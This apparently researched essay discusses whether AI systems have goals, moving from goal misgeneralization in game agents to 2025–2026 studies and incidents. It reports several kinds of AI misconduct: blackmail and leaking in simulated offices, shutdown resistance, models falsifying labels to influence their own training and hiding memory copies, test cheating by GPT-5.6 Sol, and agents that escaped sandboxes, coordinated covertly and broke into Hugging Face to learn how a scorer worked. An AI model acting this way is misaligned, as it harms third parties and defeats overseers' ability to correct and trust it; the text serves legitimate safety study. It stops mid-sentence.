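One might still doubt that running right is an aim at all. The agent ran through the permeable wall and carried on, and in the 2023 rerun it jumped uselessly against a solid one. An agent trying to reach the end of the level would presumably stop there. Perhaps this one had only a habit of pressing right and jumping when anything was in the way. The maze is better evidence of an aim, because the way to a corner often leads away from it for a while. An agent with only a habit of moving up and right would get stuck in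 the first dead end, but the trained agent reached the corner. So the maze agent had something more like a destination than the CoinRun agent, which may have had only a habit of moving right.

Even the maze agent got its goal from training and had no means of replacing it. *CoinRun* describes the closest thing to an exception, an agent with a different learning algorithm that kept learning in the test levels without receiving any information about rewards. Where the standard agent stayed stuck at the wall, this one went back for the coin. In a way, its goal had changed after training. But people had designed the algorithm to extend what an agent has learned to new situations, and the change brought the agent closer to what they had wanted.

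### What "directed" commits anyone to

Under Dennett's intentional stance, we can describe the maze agent as directed at the corner without claiming that it has a desire. An observer works out what a rational system in the agent's position would want and believe, and predicts that the agent will act accordingly. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cites Dennett's view that anything people can predict and explain in this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

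On this view, anyone who calls the maze agent directed is predicting that it will go to the corner from new starting points and in new mazes, and must give up the description if it goes elsewhere. The description does not imply that the agent is conscious, or even that its network contains anything like a picture of the corner.

Langosco and colleagues use a mathematical version of a similar idea, which they take from earlier work on "agents and devices". They compare two explanations of a path through an environment. On one, an agent is heading for some goal. On the other, a device follows a fixed table that lists what to do for each thing it meets. Nobody knows beforehand which goal or which table it might be, so the calculation averages over all of them:

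P(path if agent) = sum over goals of P(goal) × P(path, given that goal)

P(path if device) = sum over tables of P(table) × P(path, given that table)

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system earns low reward in the new environment and its observed paths are, on average, more probable if it is modelled as an agent pursuing a goal than as a device that simply maps inputs to outputs. If reward is low but the device model fits better, the system has probably just stopped working.

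The researchers tried this definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Some paths went straight to where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. Others wandered at random unless they happened to cross a familiar route, and their probability was about 0.07. The researchers generated these paths by rule to imitate each kind of behaviour, rather than taking them from the trained CoinRun agent, so the result shows only that the definition can sort clear cases. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical as the environment grows.

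Somebody also has to choose the list of possible goals. On the grid, every goal on the list was to reach some square, so "keep going right for ever" was not included. This illustrates Abel and colleagues' point that whether a system counts as pursuing a goal depends on a prior choice by whoever is judging.

### Whether this is only a convenient description

A sceptic may say that talk of ends is just shorthand. Popa discusses a version of this objection based on Wittgenstein and Georg Henrik von Wright, a Finnish philosopher of action. Von Wright used the term "quasi-teleological" for explanations that seem to be about a purpose but are really about a cause. For example, people say that a butterfly has its colours in order to avoid predators, but the butterfly has no such plan, and ordinary biological causes produced the pattern. An AI system's behaviour might likewise look purposeful but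 be fully explained by causes.

Popa accepts that AI systems do not have beliefs and desires like people's, but argues that it is still useful to credit them with a minimal kind of agency. Anyone can see how a hammer's shape serves its purpose, but the chain of causes in a machine-learning system is so long and hard to follow that people need to mention goals to explain what it does and why it goes wrong.

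This reply makes agency depend too much on what people happen not to understand. If better tools let an engineer trace every step from the screen to the button, the reason for talking about goals would disappear, although the machine would not have changed. The tests on the critic were already a small step in that direction, and they made the agent's aim clearer.

CoinRun suggests a better reply. During training, "it is after the coin" and "it is running to the right" were equally convenient descriptions of the agent, and they predicted the same behaviour in every level. When the researchers moved the coin, the first description turned out to be wrong. If such descriptions were only convenient, it could not have been wrong about anything.

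A sceptic can accept this and say that it was wrong about the agent's causal dispositions, and that the word "end" adds nothing to describing them. That may be true, but then the disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, because the sceptic agrees that there was a fact about where the agent would go and that nobody had known it. The sceptic can still reasonably deny that anything mattered to the agent, since neither the score nor the path can show that it did.

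### Ends from outside and goals nobody set

If the agent did have an end, it is unclear whose it was. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that an AI system's ends always come from outside it. In Aristotle's example, a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. AI systems get their ends in the same way, through design, training and deployment. Fourie takes talk of an AI "pursuing" something to describe how it functions, without any claim about an inner agent.

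He is mainly interested in instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve something else. Some of these follow from what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. Nobody has to build a house, but a house requires bricks and beams in a certain arrangement. Similarly, if people give an AI system a long-term goal in a place where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources even though nobody told it to. Other instrumental goals arise by accident, when separate causes such as the training data, a user's request and the place of deployment combine in a way nobody foresaw.

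Another game in the study by Langosco and colleagues fits the first half of this account well. The agent earned a reward for every chest it opened, and it needed keys for that end because each chest used one up. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

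Hypothetical necessity explains why the agent learned to collect keys, but not why it kept collecting them once it had enough. The same is true of CoinRun. In training, the character had to go right to get the coin, so going right was necessary for the end that people had imposed. When they put the coin somewhere else, the character still went right, though it no longer had to.

Fourie could classify this as an accident, since one of his examples of a contingent cause is a system that meets an input unlike its training data. No designer wanted the agent to pass the coin, and it did so because the training layout was fixed and later changed. But luck in Aristotle's sense is irregular, and the agent ran through the permeable wall every time it got there. The behaviour was accidental relative to what people wanted, but it followed regularly from training. Fourie's account allows for this too,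 because he notes that an artefact can malfunction by its makers' standards while still working according to its actual structure. The agent's structure would then explain where it goes, and the imposed end would explain only why people call that a malfunction.

He might instead say that training imposed running right as the machine's end. He could then still claim that the end came from outside, but "imposed" would mean something different. A carpenter who makes a bed knows what it is for, but this end came from a training process, and nobody had it in mind. Calling it a purpose that people gave the machine would be misleading.

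Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals and not expect to eliminate them as they would a software bug. The experiments support only part of this. Varying the levels largely removed one wrong end, which looks a lot like fixing a bug, but it doesn't protect against wrong ends nobody has thought to test for. Fourie's advice seems most useful for those.

### Popa on human goals

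Popa also thinks that the ends come from people, but she includes this in her account of AI agency. She adopts a definition of minimal agency with three conditions: the system is distinct from its environment, acts in it by itself, and does so according to a goal or norm. An animal's goals are survival and reproduction, while an AI system's goals are the purposes of the people who design and approve it. The system can set its own sub-goals, but these serve the higher goal that came with the design.

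Popa's main concern is responsibility. Suppose a rover that has learned to explore Mars drives into a hole. Some philosophers say that nobody is responsible, because the machine learned the behaviour and its designers could not have predicted it. Popa replies that the fall defeats the purpose of exploring, so the designers should have considered such cases and should improve the next version. The same reasoning applies to CoinRun, where people wanted the agent to get the coin and it failed, so it is up to those people to change the training levels.

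It helps less in explaining what the agent did. Someone who knew only the human goal would have expected the agent to go to the coin. Running right was also not a sub-goal in Popa's sense, since in the test levels it often took the agent away from the coin instead of helping it get there. Her definition has a problem either way. If the agent needs a human goal to be an agent, it seems to stop being one when somebody moves the coin, although nothing inside it has changed. If it remains an agent, it is following a norm that no person set.

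Popa could answer that the agent would never have learned to run right if people had not wanted it to collect coins. This is true, but it concerns the history of the end and not whose end it is. She lets animals have goals that nobody chose, because evolution explains them. By the same reasoning, training could give a machine a goal that nobody chose. She would point out that people guide training by an initial design, as nobody guides evolution. In CoinRun, however, the design guided the agent towards the coin and the agent learned something else. (The researchers did want to find out whether an agent could learn the wrong end, so in one respect it served a human purpose perfectly.)

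Both accounts fit the fact that the CoinRun agent is far from fully autonomous, but they work less well for an end that comes from outside the machine and is nobody's purpose. The possibility of such an end weakens the usual inference that an aim must belong to a machine's makers if it is not the machine's own.

### Cheating and the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

By 2026, the same difficulty of deciding what a system is aiming at had started to affect measurements of AI capability. METR, a nonprofit research group, uses software tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon". A 50 per cent time horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the figure does not measure how long the model can keep running.

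In June 2026, METR (2026) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from before the model's release. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment, or by a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would judge its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

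| How METR scores detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which were already few. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in the collection would take a person 16 hours or more. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*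 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

An exploit that passes the tests without solving the problem looks like the boat's circling, since it earns a high score in a way the testers did not want. But METR's score is not the reward that trained the model, and the comparison depends on that reward. If OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded exploits, the reward was wrong, as it was for the boat. If training rewarded only honest solutions, and those always happened to pass the tests as well, the model may have learned to aim at passing, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right. The first problem calls for a better reward and the second for more varied training, but METR's results do not show which is needed. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect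 how often a model cheats, whereas the boat and the CoinRun agent had no instructions to disobey.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post because it drew on confidential information. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would be more worried if later models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Moving the coin exposed the goal the CoinRun agent had learned because the agent could not recognise a test. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, often reasoned about the evaluation it was in, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misconduct. If a future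 model behaved well in every test, examiners would have to determine whether it had no such strategy or had learned not to show it, and METR says this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

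## Language models that blackmail in tests: strategy, role or misread instruction

A system that may recognise a test is hard to examine, and this problem also affects a well-known set of experiments that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2025. Language models working as an office assistant in a simulated company learned that the company was about to replace them, and many tried blackmail.

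A language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous amount of human writing to predict how a text continues. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and carry out requests. A business that uses the model can add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model reads first, and can connect the model to tools such as an email account.

### The assistant at Summit Bridge

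Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes a fictional company, Summit Bridge, that lets a model called Alex read and send all its email. In the first demonstration, Alex was Claude Sonnet 3.6, and its system prompt told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. It found in the email that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, was about to wipe it and install a system with a more global outlook, and that he was hiding an affair. The model wrote out five options, from accepting the shutdown to telling every employee about the affair, and then sent Johnson a veiled threat with a seven-minute deadline.

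In the main experiments, Anthropic gave the emails as plain text to 16 models from several developers and ran each condition 100 times per model. The researchers varied whether the company was about to replace the model and whether its new direction conflicted with a goal in the system prompt. They also wrote the story so that blackmail seemed to be the only option that would work. Colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, nobody could reach the chief executive in time, and the people next in line for Johnson's job agreed with him.

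| Model | Blackmail rate with threat and conflict | Blackmail rate with threat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. In the version with only the threat, the emails described the replacement as a better system with the same priorities, and the model had no assigned goal to protect. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing there, but Claude Opus 4 changed much less. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, some questioned whether the new system had the same priorities, and some cited ethical rules they had made up.

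Another scenario had a conflict of goals but no threat to the model. The model worked for a military contractor, and someone claiming to represent a rival firm asked it for confidential blueprints. The emails guaranteed that the company would keep the model running and made clear that a leak would gain it no influence there. Self-preservation therefore can't explain why every model leaked the documents in some runs, from 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to all runs for three others.

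Anthropic then asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. In 107 of 500 runs of the blackmail scenario, the model stated that the situation was real, and it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of those. In 324 runs it stated that it was in an evaluation, and it blackmailed in 6.5 per cent of those. Anthropic infers that its tests may understate how badly models would behave outside a test, but warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. The comparison is also weaker than an experiment in which researchers control whether the model believes the scenario is real, because here the runs are grouped by the model's own answers. Whatever led it to treat the scenario as real in some runs may also have led it to blackmail.

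The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, so the rates do not estimate how often this would happen in an ordinary office. The emails about the affair also appeared close to those about the shutdown, which may have prompted models to use the affair to prevent the shutdown, as a reader would expect in a story. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

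### What three explanations predict

The blackmail may be a self-directed strategy, in which the model has a goal of its own, such as staying in operation, and uses blackmail to pursue it.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and his colleagues, offers a different account. It distinguishes the simulator, which is the language model together with the software that draws text from it, from the many characters the simulator can produce. A character may seem to have beliefs and goals, but the paper argues that it is wrong to ascribe these to the chatbot playing it, which acts but not for goals of its own. People have written many stories about machines that fight for survival, so a prompt about an AI facing shutdown and an executive open to blackmail may just lead the model to continue the story.

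A more mundane possibility is that the model was given conflicting instructions, could not determine which took priority, and resolved the conflict badly. An employee told to "finish this whatever happens" and then to "go home at five" may also do the wrong thing without plotting against the employer.

These explanations lead to different expectations when researchers change the test:

| What researchers change | An end of its own | A character | A misread instruction |
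|---|---|---|---|
| Wording that says what comes first | The behaviour persists, perhaps better hidden | It changes if the wording suggests a different character | It disappears |
| Higher stakes for the model | It becomes more common | It becomes more common if the story calls for it | It stays the same |
| A new setting | The model seeks the same end by other means | It depends on the kind of story | It returns wherever instructions conflict, even over something trivial |

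Anthropic's variations on the test count against simple versions of each explanation. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, it still blackmailed in 37 per cent of runs. If it had only misunderstood what its employer allowed, it should have stopped. The researchers also gave it eight goals, in four opposed pairs, and it leaked documents with every one, in between 2 and 84 per cent of runs. A model with a political aim of its own would be unlikely to work for both sides, but a model playing a role or following instructions too zealously might. The difference between "real" and "evaluation" runs is consistent with a strategic model that behaves well when it thinks it is being tested. It is equally consistent with a model playing a character, since a story about an AI taking a test usually goes differently from one about an AI facing deletion.

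### Models that resisted being switched off

Misreading is easier to test in a simpler experiment that Palisade Research reported in 2025. A model worked through a series of maths problems and requested each new one. Partway through, it learned that its next request would shut down the machine. Some models prevented the shutdown and carried on with the problems.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted as complying only if it requested the next problem straight away, so even stopping to save its work was a failure. In 1,000 runs without advance warning, it complied 7 per cent of the time. When the researchers told it beforehand that a shutdown notice might come and that it must allow the shutdown, compliance rose to 84 per cent. In the remaining runs, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to find a way to finish the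 task or at least keep its answers.

The researchers then told the model that allowing the shutdown took precedence over every other instruction, and that it should do so by requesting the next problem. Compliance rose to 100 per cent and stayed there when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs with the same wording. All three models also complied every time under the original instructions if the shutdown came after they had handed in their answers.

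This is close to what the misreading explanation predicts. Gemini's reasoning also suggested that it may have been treating the task as a game. In 89 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply after a warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared Gemini to a player in an escape room who hears a voice say that taking the key will end the game early. The player might well decide that getting round the voice is the puzzle.

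Palisade had meanwhile responded to critics by making its instructions stricter. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that this mostly reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Palisade suggested several possible causes, including ambiguity and the final stages of training. ARY News' *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive* reports that it also considered survival behaviour, because models were most likely to resist when told they would never run again. Google DeepMind's result does not refute that observation, since its researchers raised the stakes only after they had made the order of priority clear. A threat might still matter when the instructions are ambiguous.

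Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's stricter wording in its test and found that it worked less well than the team's own. The team took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording, and concluded that the test was too noisy to detect a mild preference for survival. That is reasonable, but it makes misreading somewhat hard to rule out, because if resistance remains after a clarification, someone can always say that the instructions were still not clear enough. The explanation needs a limit on how much clarification a competent reader should require, and "allow yourself to be shut down" is already fairly clear.

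Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives figures from the fuller version of Palisade's study, which covered 13 models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. A request to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over all other instructions. Live Science, however, reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under similar wording. Palisade also varied the instruction's position in the prompt, which may account for the discrepancy. Until someone explains it, Grok 4's results are poor evidence for either side.

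Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he objects to the inference that future models will resist when their actions are about to cause a catastrophe. Palisade's study used one task, in which continuing harmed nobody, and most of the remaining resistance came from a single model. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication, leaves open whether resistance would return under greater pressure, even with Google DeepMind's clearer instructions.

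In a comment below Google DeepMind's post, one reader objected that the clearer instructions missed the point, because almost any task is harder to complete after a shutdown, so a model that reasons well about its task will find a reason to avoid one. On this view, the clarification shows only that today's models give more weight to explicit instructions than to that reason. One of the post's defenders replied that a goal adopted from a prompt differs greatly from one that a model carries across contexts. The defender argued that a model whose goals come only from prompts is a powerful and dangerous tool, but that people can still tell it what takes priority.

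Both can be right, because they are talking about different things. The commenter describes what Fourie, following Aristotle, calls hypothetical necessity, in which a given end requires certain means. This necessity could make many models resist shutdown even if none valued survival and each took its end from whoever wrote the prompt. A self-directed strategy also requires an end that would persist under a different prompt.

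### The lesson of the signing chimpanzees

Another objection is that researchers have been too quick to see plans of any kind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and thinks the risks should be studied with better evidence.

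The apes impressed almost everyone at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers lived with the animals and wrote down their best moments, but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could make sentences, recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Nim seemed to have learned that more signing brought the treat sooner.

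Summerfield and colleagues find a similar reliance on anecdote in AI research. In one famous story, GPT-4 deceived a human worker into solving a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. Accounts of it often leave out that a researcher suggested hiring the worker and did the web browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also criticize the lack of control conditions. If a model is told both to finish some problems and to shut down, and it wavers between the two, a researcher can report that it tried to avoid shutdown. A model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and then learned that another was better, but nobody would interpret that as a threat to humanity.

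Critics of the blackmail study say that its story blocked other ways to reach the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The study therefore shows that models can produce blackmail but gives little evidence of how likely they are to do so elsewhere. The critics also object to describing the models as willing or intending to blackmail, since an actor can play a gangster convincingly, even in improvised scenes, without wanting to hurt anyone.

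The criticism about anecdotes fits the GPT-4 story much better than Anthropic's study, which reported rates over 100 runs and released its code. Anthropic also ran a control condition in which the blackmail vanished, which shows that the threat or the conflict was causing it. The study lacked a control with a harmless conflict, like the one about desserts. Such a control would be useful but could not settle everything, because blackmail, unlike recommending the wrong dessert, breaks a rule that the models usually follow. In several cases the models wrote that blackmail was unethical before they went ahead with it.

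The more serious criticism is that researchers read too much into the models' behavior. Anthropic concluded that the models had deliberately chosen harm, partly because they weighed the options in their written reasoning and chose blackmail. But a model playing a calculating character would write the same reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues concede that their comparison of AI models to chimpanzees fails in one respect, because AI models are improving quickly and the chimpanzees were not.

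### When a role does real damage

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* notes that once a chatbot can affect the world, for instance by sending email, the difference between playing a character that acts for itself and really acting for itself begins to look "a little moot". The paper's role-play account is therefore not meant to be reassuring. If Johnson had been real, he would have received the same threat whether or not the model was playing a role. By 2026 an autonomous agent had published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

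Summerfield and colleagues reply that a model that only follows instructions is less worrying, because people can tell it what to do. That is true if the model reliably obeys, but Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in more than a third of runs after an instruction that should have stopped it. So a model can be hard to direct even when it is playing a role.

The comparison with an actor also suggests that there is a person behind the role. We trust an actor who plays a gangster because we believe the person offstage is different. On Shanahan's account, a chatbot has no offstage self and is role-play "all the way down". So there may be no hidden schemer, but also no decent person behind the role to rely on. The chatbot's behaviour depends on which character the next prompt calls up and how firmly training has fixed a particular one.

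If training fixed one character so firmly that a model showed it in every setting and kept working towards the same things, playing that role would be hard to distinguish from having goals of its own. People also acquire much of their character from others, and we do not usually say that they are only acting. It is therefore better to ask whether the behaviour persists across settings than whether a model "really means" what it writes.

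### Newer models and the problem of passing

Anthropic's newer models no longer produce the best-known result. *Teaching Claude why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the test, with no blackmail. Anthropic also found that training on prompts very similar to the test can suppress blackmail without necessarily improving behaviour in other settings.

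The scores are hard to interpret because newer models recognise the test scenario. According to the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic's release document for the model), quoted by Willison, the model often stated that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how it would behave in a real emergency. In later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, and blackmail rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Some of the good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test. But 7 per cent is still far below the 79 per cent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that much of the improvement is genuine, provided the suppression worked.

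An independent replication posted on the LessWrong forum, *From 8B to Frontier* (2026), tested 22 models from nine developers on blackmail, and ran ten models through the leaking scenario and a more extreme one. In the extreme scenario, which Anthropic had also used and called extremely contrived, the executive is trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. The work has not been peer reviewed, and another language model classified the responses. These are some of the rates under the standard instructions:

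| Model | Blackmail | Leaking documents | Letting the executive die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 49% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 78% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% |

The wording of the prompt greatly changed how often some models blackmailed. GPT-4.1 did so in 91 per cent of runs under the standard prompt, in 71 per cent when it learned that a compliance team would review its actions, and in 9 per cent with explicit safety instructions. That drop is hard to reconcile with the model having a firm goal of its own. DeepSeek V3.2 behaved more like a model with a stable goal. It blackmailed in 73 per cent of runs even with the safety instructions, and being watched made little difference. But the three scenarios are versions of one plot, in which an assistant called Alex has a quarrel with the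 company it works for, so a model that always plays Alex as a villain would get the same scores as one with a stable goal.

*From 8B to Frontier* suggests that the newest Claude and GPT models may have absorbed an ethical principle, citing responses in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the manipulation in the story and explains why survival would not justify blackmail. The same responses also identify the scenario as a test. Either an ethical principle or an ability to recognize tests would produce a score of zero, so telling them apart would require a scenario that the model mistakes for a real situation.

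### Looking for the same end in a different story

Anthropic and outside researchers have since tried more varied settings. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated AI laboratory where the model under test managed a colleague's experiment. The experiment would change another model's inner workings, and the model under test had objected that this would remove the other model's ability to withdraw consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. Most other models interfered in some runs but told the team; the only one to hide its interference was Kimi K2.6, in a single run.

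Gemini's apparent concern for other AI systems did not carry over to another experiment by Lynch and colleagues. If protecting AI systems from people were an end of its own, Gemini should have acted on it there too. Models had to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction, and some of these refusals concerned experiments designed to cause distress in other AI models. The researchers said that a truthful label would help train such refusals out of future models, yet Gemini gave a false label in only 1.1 per cent of cases. In the laboratory story, Gemini had read a record of its own earlier objections and of a manager restricting what it could post. That record gave Gemini an aggrieved character to play, which the labelling task did not.

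Gemini also resisted deletion in one simulated deployment. Its instructions were to accept a shutdown gracefully, but it made copies of its memory, and when its user asked it to remove the public copy, it kept a hidden one. We would expect this kind of behaviour from a model with a survival drive. But the evidence is a single transcript that researchers found by searching for failures, so it calls for the same caution as Washoe's "water bird".

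The Claude models, by contrast, did not secretly sabotage the experiment, but they often labelled refusals falsely. The correct label was always "non-compliant", because the AI in the transcript had declined to do what its operator asked. When the researchers said that transcripts with this label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 per cent of the time. With the same transcripts and labelling rule, it was wrong only 3.3 per cent of the time when they said that transcripts labelled "compliant" would serve as the bad examples, so that the truthful label would protect refusals.

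Misreading the definition explains part of the false labelling. Some models produced the argument that an AI refusing a harmful order is complying with a higher rule, and a stricter definition reduced false labels considerably. Under the stricter definition, many Claude models declined to give any label, which Anthropic's published principles permit. But an unclear definition cannot explain why the errors nearly disappeared when only the consequences changed. With the original definition, several models also gave false labels when explicitly allowed to decline, up to 26.7 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

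The pattern also held in a different setting. Lynch and colleagues asked models to audit another AI in full and write a report ending with a label. Claude Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten runs in which a truthful label would have counted against refusal, and none of the ten in which a truthful label would have protected it. The behaviour depended on the expected result in two quite different tasks, as we would expect if the model had a stable goal. This is better evidence of such a goal than the blackmail was, although the scenario involved no villain and no threat to anyone's survival. Lynch and colleagues chose refusals about AI welfare and mass surveillance, which Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the results may not extend to other subjects.

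The goal came from Anthropic, which trains its models to refuse seriously harmful requests. But Anthropic did not ask them to protect that habit by falsifying records, and under its principles, they should not influence their own training without permission. Samuel would have called this a subsidiary intention, derived from a purpose that people had supplied. However, he was describing a program whose rules he could print out, and nobody wrote the rule by which Claude put preserving a value ahead of giving an accurate label. Lynch and colleagues varied the consequences of the label but not the value, so their results cannot show whether a model could come to reject the value for reasons of its own.

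## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. Nobody had told them to do it. In the tests that produced blackmail, researchers had invented the company, the executive and the threat, but here the company was real and nobody had written a scenario that made the break-in seem like the only option.

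Each agent was a language model working through a long task by itself, with tools such as a command line. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a target program and a particular vulnerability. To prove that it got in, the agent must retrieve a piece of data called a flag, and it was told it would fail if it used any other vulnerability. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which were meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. It also switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure everything the models could do.

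Two long accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report begins with events in May. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' messages to each other. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from what they published.

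### Warnings in May and June

On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get to the internet through one of its few tools, a shared store of software packages. It failed, but left a file in the store. Four days later another agent that was missing a file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some had reached the internet through the store. At about that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the store as a message board.

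On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and the message board but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weakness it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July with an empty replacement store.

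### The attack

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of them, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, concluded that its task was impossible because the bug it had to use could never reveal the flag. It had noticed other agents using the same store, so it left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, a second agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget took over PHASEONE10841's notes and began to assign work to others.

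On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next morning agents began extracting data from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they could run their own commands there. Before the attack, 533 agents had used the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Early on 12 July many agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on the 13th. By then the agents had copied four of its private code repositories.

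Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that METR had caught cheating in June.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July, while investigating a separate alarm about its own systems, and said so publicly the next day.

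### A check that did not exist

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI's August report also describes agents trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack instead "seemed primarily motivated" by the aim of understanding how the evaluation scored its results.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. So they looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate, such as replacing the target program with an easier one or altering their transcripts. They hoped Hugging Face had records of other ExploitGym runs, or code, that would show how the scorer worked.

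The investigators had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several motives:

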